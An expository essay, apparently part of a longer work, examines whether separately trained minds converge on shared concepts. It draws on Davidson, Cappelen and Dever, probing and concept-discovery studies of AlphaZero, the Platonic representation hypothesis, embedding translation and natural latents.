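Testing more language models adds little. The ten models in Nguyen and Salim's study all learned from large collections of human writing that must overlap a good deal, so their agreement provides little more evidence than one model's answer would. A failure would be more informative than a success. If models persistently failed to acquire the concept of knowledge despite so many examples, that would be some evidence that it depends on something peculiar to human or animal minds.

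Removing words such as "know" and "believe" from the training text wouldn't solve the problem either, because the characters in the stories would still act on what they had seen. If a model recovered the concept of knowledge from such text, that would show that the concept is useful for predicting people, though it might not be useful for predicting anything else.

A better test would use no human text. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind came close to this in 2018 with a network trained to predict what simple artificial agents would do next, based on how they had moved around a grid. In some trials, an object moved while it was out of an agent's sight, and the network predicted that the agent would act as if the object were still in its old place. The network's training included no text about false beliefs. But the researchers had designed the agents with a limited field of view and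 had trained the network only to predict them. It never had to question the agents or decide which of them to trust.

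## AlphaZero's chess ideas: concepts that people did not have

A mind that learned nothing from people might sort the world into categories that nobody has a word for. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that it makes no sense to imagine a mind whose thoughts are entirely untranslatable into ours, which would limit how different any mind's concepts could be from our own.

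A conceptual scheme is a way of organising experience. Many writers have supposed that distant cultures, or scientists before and after a revolution, have different ones. Davidson treated this as a claim about translation, so that two groups have different schemes only if nobody could translate one group's language into the other's. His case against total failure of translation runs roughly like this:

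1. To count something as a speaker or thinker, we have to credit it with particular beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. We can't work out beliefs that specific without interpreting what it says.
3. At the start we know neither what its words mean nor what it believes. At most, we can tell which sentences it accepts as true, and when.
4. To get from there to meanings, we have to assume that it is right about most things, as we see them. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.
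5. Anything we can recognise as a thinker will therefore turn out to share most of our beliefs.

People do this on a small scale all the time. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) If he can see the boat clearly, he probably uses "yawl" differently from you. But you can conclude this only by assuming that he sees much the same boat as you do.

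Davidson also argued against the possibility that an untranslatable mind could exist without our being able to recognise it. Its beliefs would have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he held that we don't understand what truth is for a language apart from translating it into one we know. Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that people who never developed mentally beyond the age of nine couldn't understand general relativity, and that we might be in the same position towards some other mind. His example is a good reason to think that some truths could be permanently beyond us, but it isn't a case of total failure of translation, because nine-year-olds and physicists agree about everyday things such as chairs and rain.

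Davidson allowed for smaller failures of translation. A language may have a word that no expression of ours matches, and we can make sense of this if both languages describe the same objects. He also denied that his argument shows everyone shares one scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either. So he offers no support for the claim that different minds converge.

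### Content that no human concept expresses

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that an AI system could have alien content, meaning that it represents something no human concept expresses. They imagine a town where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs, and finds a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a new disease, or something that doesn't fit our idea of a disease or any other category we have.

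In this example we know what kind of thing the system has found, because it sorts cases into those that have the factor and those that don't. In their second example we don't know even that. An AI that makes maps and can improve its own methods might combine space, time and politics in one diagram, where each symbol has meaning only in relation to all the others. The diagram would have no part that names a thing and no part that describes it, unlike the sentence "the river is deep". Even a system that writes fluent English could be using our words to express something alien to us.

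Cappelen and Dever have two replies to Davidson. One is that we could recognise an activity as intelligent sorting, try to interpret it, and find that none of our categories sorts things the same way. Davidson can accept most of this, because the AI in the town is still sorting patients and birds that we can identify too, but the map is a harder case for him.

Their other, more fundamental reply is that Davidson's method needs a subject with beliefs and desires. They think current AI systems have no desires and only something analogous to beliefs. If they are right, the method can't be applied to these systems. Dennett's intentional stance has the same limitation, since it also starts from beliefs and desires. Davidson could answer that a system without beliefs has no content either and is only a mechanism with useful outputs, but that seems too strict for a system that reliably separates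 malignant tumours from benign ones.

### Bridging and integration

If we can't translate such a system's output, Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to understand it. One, *bridging*, is finding a near counterpart among our own concepts. This may be a similar category, or a concept whose content partly overlaps, as a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows. Where neither works, we can look for a concept that has the same function. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, while "I am in pain" describes it. The two differ in meaning, but someone who hears one as the other will understand most of what matters.

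*Integration* means learning the new concept ourselves. Inventing a word, say "gloobish", and defining it as "whatever the machine detects when its red light flashes" tells us nothing about the category, just as defining a new English word as whatever some Greek sentence means doesn't teach anyone what the sentence says. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to mean the property itself, with the machine being only part of the explanation of how the word got that meaning. They aren't sure this is possible, because we normally defer to experts who know more than we do, and a machine may not be capable of knowledge. They suggest that people might learn the alien category from examples if it is at least a way of sorting things.

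Both remedies depend on what gives the machine's states their meaning. A theory of how meaning gets fixed is called a metasemantics. On one popular account of names, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads from him to us. Other accounts appeal to speakers' intentions or a community's conventions. A system without intentions or conventions would need an *alien metasemantics*, in which something else fixes what its states mean. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the meaning of an output from GPT-3, an early large language model, might depend partly on how a web archive collected the text in the model's training data. An alien metasemantics doesn't have to produce alien content, since GPT-3 could still mean exactly what we mean by "snow is white".

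This freedom needs a limit. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that their pet rock is saying it's snowing, and that the position of a rock's quartz crystals fixes what it means. To rule this out, they ask what we use content for, which includes explaining what someone does and judging whether it was sensible. The crystals don't explain anything the rock does, but the states of an AI that guides an economy might explain why it did well or badly. This seems the right test, although it relies on our own idea of what content is for. If a machine had nothing like action or evidence, they would look for something even more abstract that it shares with us, and they admit that this search may never end.

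### The human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a good place to look for alien content because it became much better at chess than any person without seeing a human game. Its neural network takes in a position, assigns a probability to each possible next move, and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore lines of play. The network started with random parameters and no chess knowledge. AlphaZero then played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games.

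McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar chess concepts in this network. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety and the threats each side faces, came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose scoring rules people wrote. For each concept, the researchers trained simple probes, like those used on Othello-GPT, to read its value from the network's internal numbers. They typically trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They did this for every layer of the network at many stages of its training.

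The probes recovered many human concepts, at least in part. They usually did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so the trained network must have computed something that made the concepts easier to detect. In many cases accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly.

The match with human concepts was imperfect, and for some concepts it got worse as AlphaZero improved. The network's internal numbers predicted Stockfish's score for threats increasingly well at first, then less well. Something similar happened in the later layers with the value of the pieces. In 12 of the probe's worst errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score, its prediction favoured White too much, and White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero had apparently taken the coming capture into account, while Stockfish's formula scored the board as it stood.

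AlphaZero's play also developed differently from human chess. Early in training, it tried different openings from the ones people first played, and a wider variety of them.

These results are better evidence of convergence than any from a language model, because AlphaZero couldn't have copied the concepts from people. But a probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. To find concepts that people don't have, researchers need a method that doesn't start from a human label.

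### Extracting a concept without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can teach to another learner, who can then use it to solve a problem. They assume each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each of the network's internal numbers.

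To find a direction, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with lines it rejects. Let z⁺ be the network's internal numbers at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ the numbers at the same step of a rejected line. They look for weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

where the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Among the weights that satisfy this, they choose those with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reverse the inequality.)

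A real layer has up to 16,384 numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose they are (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) on the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one, so whatever the middle number measures could explain AlphaZero's choice.

This produces a great many candidates, and some of them are useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

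- *Late learning.* They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late.
- *Teachability.* For each concept, they found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
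- *Novelty.* They asked whether patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept's direction better than patterns in grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Of every 1,000 candidates that reached the teachability stage, about 24 passed it, and 17 or 18 of those also passed the novelty test.

The novelty test relies on AlphaZero's games producing more varied responses in its network than human games do. When the researchers fed 17,184 positions from each source into the network, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions of variation in one late layer, and human games produced 7,857. The positions themselves were about equally varied. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, but both figures describe how AlphaZero's network responds to the games. Human games may also leave out ideas that grandmasters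 understand but never play, perhaps because they are too risky.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four volunteers. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to find the best move in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

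| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The seemingly pointless detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two of four.

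Schut and colleagues tested whether the grandmasters had learned 13 concepts, and found improvement on eight, no change on three and a decline on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which they consider statistically significant. That standard error seems too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, any whole-number changes that fit these results give a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain might still be significant, but a simpler test that counts only the direction of each change gives weaker evidence. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would go the same way about 11 per cent of the time.

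The study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved only because the puzzles in the final round were easier or because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept, though they doubt that such experienced players needed a reminder to look for unobvious ideas. Their test with the earlier versions of AlphaZero was better designed, because it compared training on a concept with training on random positions. Training on the concept worked much better, although it also improved the earlier versions' play in random positions. A similar test for people would teach each grandmaster some concepts, then use puzzles based on both those concepts and others.

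### New concepts or new priorities

Even if the grandmasters learned something, it may not have been a new concept. Schut and colleagues found links between the concept in the bishop puzzle and two familiar ones, gaining space and recapturing pieces. Linking concepts in this way is bridging in Cappelen and Dever's sense, while learning from the puzzles is closer to integration. Schut and colleagues accept that the component ideas were already known and say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines them. They also say that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces, and more to space and active play.

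That could mean that AlphaZero has different concepts, or that it has ours and holds different opinions about when they matter. Davidson denied that any general principle or evidence could force us to choose between these descriptions. McGrath and colleagues' result about threats is ambiguous in the same way. AlphaZero may have moved away from the human concept of a threat, or it may just be better than Stockfish's formula at judging what is threatening. The difference matters to anyone who cites AlphaZero as proof of alien concepts, because an unusual opinion about when a familiar concept matters is much less alien than a concept we lack.

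The clearest conceptual difference is an idea that people have and AlphaZero lacked. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. The grandmaster thought this was the worst drawing move in practice, since Black could have kept playing without risk and waited for White to go wrong. Schut and colleagues quote the grandmaster as saying, "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play." In every game, human players need the idea that an opponent might overlook something they can see. AlphaZero had no use for this idea because it learned by playing an opponent exactly as strong as itself.

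### The shared board and the missing concepts

AlphaZero and a grandmaster can choose different moves from the same description of a position. Both work with the same 64 squares, pieces and legal moves, and with nearly the same goal. Davidson held that we can identify a local failure of translation only against a shared background like this one. Chess supplies the whole background in advance, and AlphaZero's designers built it in. The network didn't have to learn that bishops exist, because its input already recorded which piece stood on which square.

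This also limits what the human concepts in AlphaZero show about convergence. If losing your king loses the game, any strong player has to notice when the king is under attack. The rules make some concepts so useful that two very different learners will both find them, much as Minsky expected of aliens who have to manage limited resources. But the rules of chess are far narrower than the demands of life in the world, and a mind with other senses and needs might have no such common ground with us. The drawn game shows that even a small difference in a player's goal can make a concept useless to it.

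Schut and colleagues' study also couldn't have found concepts that nobody can learn. They wanted ideas worth teaching, so they kept only those that another learner could pick up from examples. They also looked only for concepts that correspond to simple directions in the network, so they would have missed any that it represents in a more complex way. The success with the grandmasters therefore shows, at most, that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas. It doesn't show what share of them people can learn.

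Many of the 97.6 per cent of candidates that failed at the teachability stage probably applied to a single position or duplicated something that earlier versions already knew, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a collection of alien concepts. The filter also tested teachability on a network with AlphaZero's architecture, which is a poor substitute for a person. It could have removed ideas that a grandmaster would grasp at once and kept others that no human could learn.

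One concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which involved playing for space while behind in material, may be of the second kind. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles and understood the general plan, but chose a different move in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult, or that the player needed more examples. The grandmaster had only four, so this failure is weak evidence that people can't learn the concept.

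People can also understand an idea without being able to use it. In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a queen move that looked dangerous but was safe because of a precise sequence of replies. The grandmaster followed the solution and admired it, but would have worried about leaving the queens on the board. Even a person who understands the concept behind such a move may not be able to calculate far enough in a real game to know when it will work.

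Researchers looking for concepts that people cannot learn would have to start with the ones this study discarded. They could suppress each one inside AlphaZero's network and keep those whose suppression makes it play worse. They could then try to teach these to strong players, with many more examples and a chance to play out the positions against AlphaZero. If every attempt failed, they would still have to find out whether the players had not learned the concept or had learned it but could not use it quickly enough.

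## Separately trained networks: whether they come to represent the world alike

The studies of AlphaZero compared a single network with people. If different minds tend to converge on the same categories, networks that learn separately from different material should also come to resemble one another. Researchers can check this without naming any of the categories.

A network turns each item it receives, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers. The hundredth number in one network's list has nothing to do with the hundredth in another's, so researchers compare how the two networks arrange the same items. They find which items each network places closest together and count how often these match. The more matches there are, the higher the networks' *representational alignment*.

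Suppose a vision network receives photographs of four animals, and a language model receives only the captions. Here are some invented results:

| Animal | Nearest neighbour, vision network | Nearest neighbour, language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf | Wolf | Yes |
| Wolf | Husky | Husky | Yes |
| Poodle | Sheep | Husky | No |
| Sheep | Poodle | Wolf | No |

The vision network puts the poodle next to the sheep, perhaps because both are woolly, while the language model puts it next to the other dog. If each network picks the k nearest neighbours of every item, the score is the average, over all the items, of

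(number of neighbours the two networks share) / k

Here k is 1 and two of the four neighbours match, so the score is 0.5. That is not far above the roughly 0.33 expected by chance, since each animal has only three possible neighbours. The studies of vision and language models mostly use ten neighbours among 1,024 items, where chance gives about 0.01.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on photographs and networks trained on sentences are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They compared photographs and sentences to shadows of the same world, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things and take them for reality.

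Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks, using 1,000 photographs of places. The networks that could do more of a set of 19 image tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. They then gave vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched the vision networks' arrangement of the pictures. The highest score was 0.16, meaning the two networks shared an average of 1.6 out of ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

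They also built a map of how similar colours are from counts of which colours appear near each other in small photographs, and a second map from the way text-trained networks represent 20 colour words. Both maps roughly matched the one that describes how people perceive colour. But the text came from people who can see, so the second map may reflect human vision.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

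- *More tasks.* Fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten, so networks that have to do more have fewer ways to differ.
- *More capacity.* If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to find something close to it.
- *A bias towards simplicity.* Many representations fit the same data, but training tends to find simple ones, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks.

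The argument from simplicity resembles Minsky's sparseness principle and has the same weakness, because what is simple depends on the machine. The vision networks and language models in the comparison were all transformers, so the same things may have been simple for all of them because of their shared design. The argument from capacity assumes that there is one best representation. The argument from tasks is the most promising for minds in general, but it works only if the minds face many of the same tasks. Huh and colleagues admit that a system that predicts the shapes of proteins may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

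They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. One common kind of training places two items close together if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Apart from a constant, the closeness of items a and b is

log( P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

Suppose that rain and umbrellas each appear in 10 per cent of observations, and appear together in 5 per cent. If they were independent, they would appear together in 1 per cent, so they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. This ratio is the same whether we count pictures or descriptions, so networks trained on either will place rain and umbrellas equally close together.

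Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Many different pictures fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and no caption conveys everything about watching a total eclipse. Some statements are also very hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Chance, detail and captions

Large networks can appear to converge even when they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. Some measures compare all the distances between items at once, and these give unrelated networks higher scores when the networks use more numbers to represent each item. Researchers also don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing two 30-layer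 networks this way gives 900 chances of a high score by luck, compared with 100 for two 10-layer networks.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and calculated the highest score again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold that scores from shuffled captions seldom exceed. A real score s then becomes (s − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if it is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.125.

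After this correction, the correlation between the language model's capability and a popular measure that uses all the distances fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

Even that agreement may be rough. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with much larger collections. A vision network and a language model scored 0.135 when the neighbours came from 1,024 items, but 0.008 when they came from 15 million. Pairs of networks of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

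In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may simply be the few other cars. Among millions of pictures, the vision network can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1 per cent of it, the agreement held steady. They concluded that the networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. (Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so on their view the agreement that survived the correction for chance was agreement about broad categories too.)

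Koepke and colleagues tested whether the captions had left too much out by using descriptions of up to 500 words. They ranked every pair of images by how far apart each network placed them, then correlated the rankings. Longer descriptions increased agreement, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, with vision and language models agreeing only 51 to 58 per cent as well as two vision networks did. When they compared only images within the same category, the figure was 77 to 85 per cent. This fits awkwardly with their account, because it suggests that details within a category aren't the only source of disagreement, or even the largest.

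They also reported that the newest language models no longer became more aligned with vision as they improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so length wasn't the main factor. Scores on mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with alignment.

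Herbst and colleagues also help show what counts as a high score. On two sets of captioned photographs, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Some pairs scored higher than CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions. But these tests again used 1,024 items, so the objection about details still applies.

### Shared sources

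Koepke and colleagues call the agreement on broad categories "expected from overlapping internet data". Even a vision network trained without captions learns from pictures that people chose to take and post, and people both photograph and write about dogs, weddings and cars. The networks may therefore agree because both have learned what people pay attention to. Language models are weak evidence about the concept of knowledge for the same reason, since they may have inherited it from people. Developers add to the problem by aiming for humanlike systems, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A cleaner test would use a vision network trained on footage that nobody framed, such as video from cameras attached to wild animals.

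*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a network's representation depends on the test items it receives as well as on the network, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain alignment fully. It adds that researchers don't yet agree on what networks are supposed to be converging towards.

Alignment also doesn't settle what a network's states mean. If the price of an orange depends only on its weight, arranging oranges by weight or by price gives each orange the same neighbours, even though one arrangement represents weight and the other price. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that, without an account of what fixes a state's content, the Platonic hypothesis may treat a mere correlation as representation. It suggests examining how networks use their internal states in particular tasks, much as researchers did when they changed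 Othello-GPT's record of the board and checked whether its moves changed.

### Translation without a dictionary

The best evidence of detailed agreement concerns networks that all work with text. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, took a million embeddings from each of two such models, with no passages in common, and trained a further network to translate between them. Nobody told it which embeddings corresponded. It had to meet three main requirements:

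1. The translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from the second model's real ones.
2. Translating an embedding into the second model's format and back should return the original.
3. The distances between passages should survive translation.

The researchers then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether each translation was closer to the right passage's embedding than to any of 8,191 others. For pairs of five text models, it was closest 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Some of these models were so similar that their embeddings matched without translation, but the method also worked between models whose untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance.

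This is like learning to translate between two languages from separate libraries, with no dictionary and no book in common. It can succeed only if the two sets of embeddings have nearly the same shape, so success is stronger evidence that the networks represent the world alike than an overlap of one or two neighbours in ten.

The translators needed plenty of data and similar material, though. With only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, accuracy fell to about 1 per cent. All the training passages came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia text. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent depending on the pair of models. For translation to and from CLIP, which had also learned from images, it ranged from nearly zero to 72 per cent. Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, so their results don't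 show that a very different learner would arrive at the same arrangement.

### Wentworth's natural abstractions

In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, an account of which features of the world networks should converge on if they do converge. Most details of a system make no difference to anything far away from it. For example, the exact path of one air molecule in a room soon stops mattering to anything on the other side, while the temperature matters everywhere. A good summary keeps the information relevant at a distance and drops the rest. Wentworth expects many kinds of learner to find the same summaries, and he expects most everyday human concepts to be summaries of this sort.

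Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. A *latent* is something that a learner's model uses to explain what it observes. Imagine a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container, and let X₁ and X₂ be complete descriptions of the molecules in two well-separated regions. A latent Λ is *natural* over these regions if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once you know Λ, neither region tells you anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
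- *Redundancy.* You can work out Λ from either region alone.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once you know the temperature, the positions of the molecules on the left don't help you predict those on the right.

A natural latent contains everything the two regions share and nothing else, so changing the summary slightly breaks one condition or the other. If the summary gives the temperature plus the position of one molecule on the left, it fails redundancy, because nobody could work out that position from the right-hand region. A summary that gives only whether the temperature is above 20 degrees fails mediation, because you could still learn more about the right from the exact temperature on the left.

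Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both regions. Bob may use any latent that explains the whole connection between the regions. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, the value of Bob's latent determines the value of hers. Alice could read her latent from either region, so it is information that the regions share. Bob's latent must contain all such information, or it wouldn't explain the whole connection.

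They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the complete description of the left-hand region as his latent, because once you know that description, the left-hand region can't tell you anything more about the right-hand one. For the guarantee to hold, it must then be possible to work out Alice's latent from the left-hand region alone. The same argument applies to the right-hand region. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two can differ only in how they express the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

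These results still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches usually agree, unless the coin is nearly fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines which side comes up more often to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit.

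### From translation to convergence

The theorems show when Alice's concept can be translated into Bob's terms, but they don't show that Bob has the concept. If he stores a complete description of the left-hand region, he has enough information to calculate the temperature, but he may never have thought to do so. Wentworth and Lorell argue for convergence only by saying that we should "intuitively expect" learners with limited capacity to use natural latents, since these are the smallest summaries that suffice. This is plausible and close to Minsky's argument from limited resources, but they haven't proved it.

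The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob already predict the same things and divide the world into the same parts. In a 2023 review of Wentworth's earlier work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that his definitions depended on this choice of parts. They also objected that his theorems concerned infinitely large systems and had little experimental evidence behind them. The newer theorems partly address the complaint about infinite systems because they allow for approximation. But a bat and a person may not agree on what to predict, and some sets of observations have no natural latent.

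Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues, among others, as evidence that networks converge in practice. The later doubts about how much vision and language models agree therefore also weaken the case for natural abstractions.

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that whether networks represent the world alike depends on the kind of concept. Del Rivo thinks that once a system can recognise dogs reliably, more capable successors are unlikely to improve on the features people use. This isn't a claim that every mind would have the concept of a dog in the first place.

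Theoretical concepts look less stable. People have replaced most of their ideas about physics since ancient Greece but have kept much the same idea of a dog, so Del Rivo expects advanced machines to go on replacing theoretical concepts until people can no longer understand the new ones. The computation required would slow this down, since tasks such as aiming a cannon don't require quantum mechanics. A third group of concepts serves a particular purpose, such as that of a pawn, which only someone inventing or playing a game like chess would think of.

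### Concepts that describe minds

The concept of knowledge is as familiar as the concept of a dog, but nobody can see knowledge. If Craig is right that people needed the concept to pick out good informants, it may be more like the concept of a pawn, and a mind with no use for informants might never form it.

The alignment studies mostly compare how networks represent objects and scenes, so they can't settle whether separately trained networks share a concept such as knowledge. A photograph of a woman opening a drawer looks the same whether she knows that her keys are in it or is right only by luck. Two networks could therefore represent drawers, keys and hands in exactly the same way without either distinguishing knowledge from a belief that is true by luck.

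The conditions for a natural latent apply to minds, and they may favour belief over knowledge. Suppose a woman is looking for her keys and her husband asks where they are. If she is honest, her belief about where they are explains why her answer matches where she looks, and we can work out that belief from either. But we can't work out from either whether she *knows* where the keys are, because she would look in the same place and give the same answer if someone had secretly moved them. A learner that also has to predict whether she will find the keys needs to represent how her belief is connected with the facts, which is closer to having the concept of knowledge.

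How useful these concepts are therefore depends on which minds a learner has to predict. A network that forecasts the weather doesn't have to predict any. Both players in a chess game can see the whole board, so AlphaZero could become very strong without having to represent an opponent as not knowing where a piece is. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a strong player has to consider what the others have and haven't seen.

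Researchers could train several poker networks of different designs without any human games, then compare how the networks group situations in which the cards are the same but different players have seen them. If the networks independently grouped these situations by what each player had seen, they would have converged on something like the simple concept of knowledge that apes may have. They would have converged because their opponents, like an ape's rivals, can be ignorant of things that matter.
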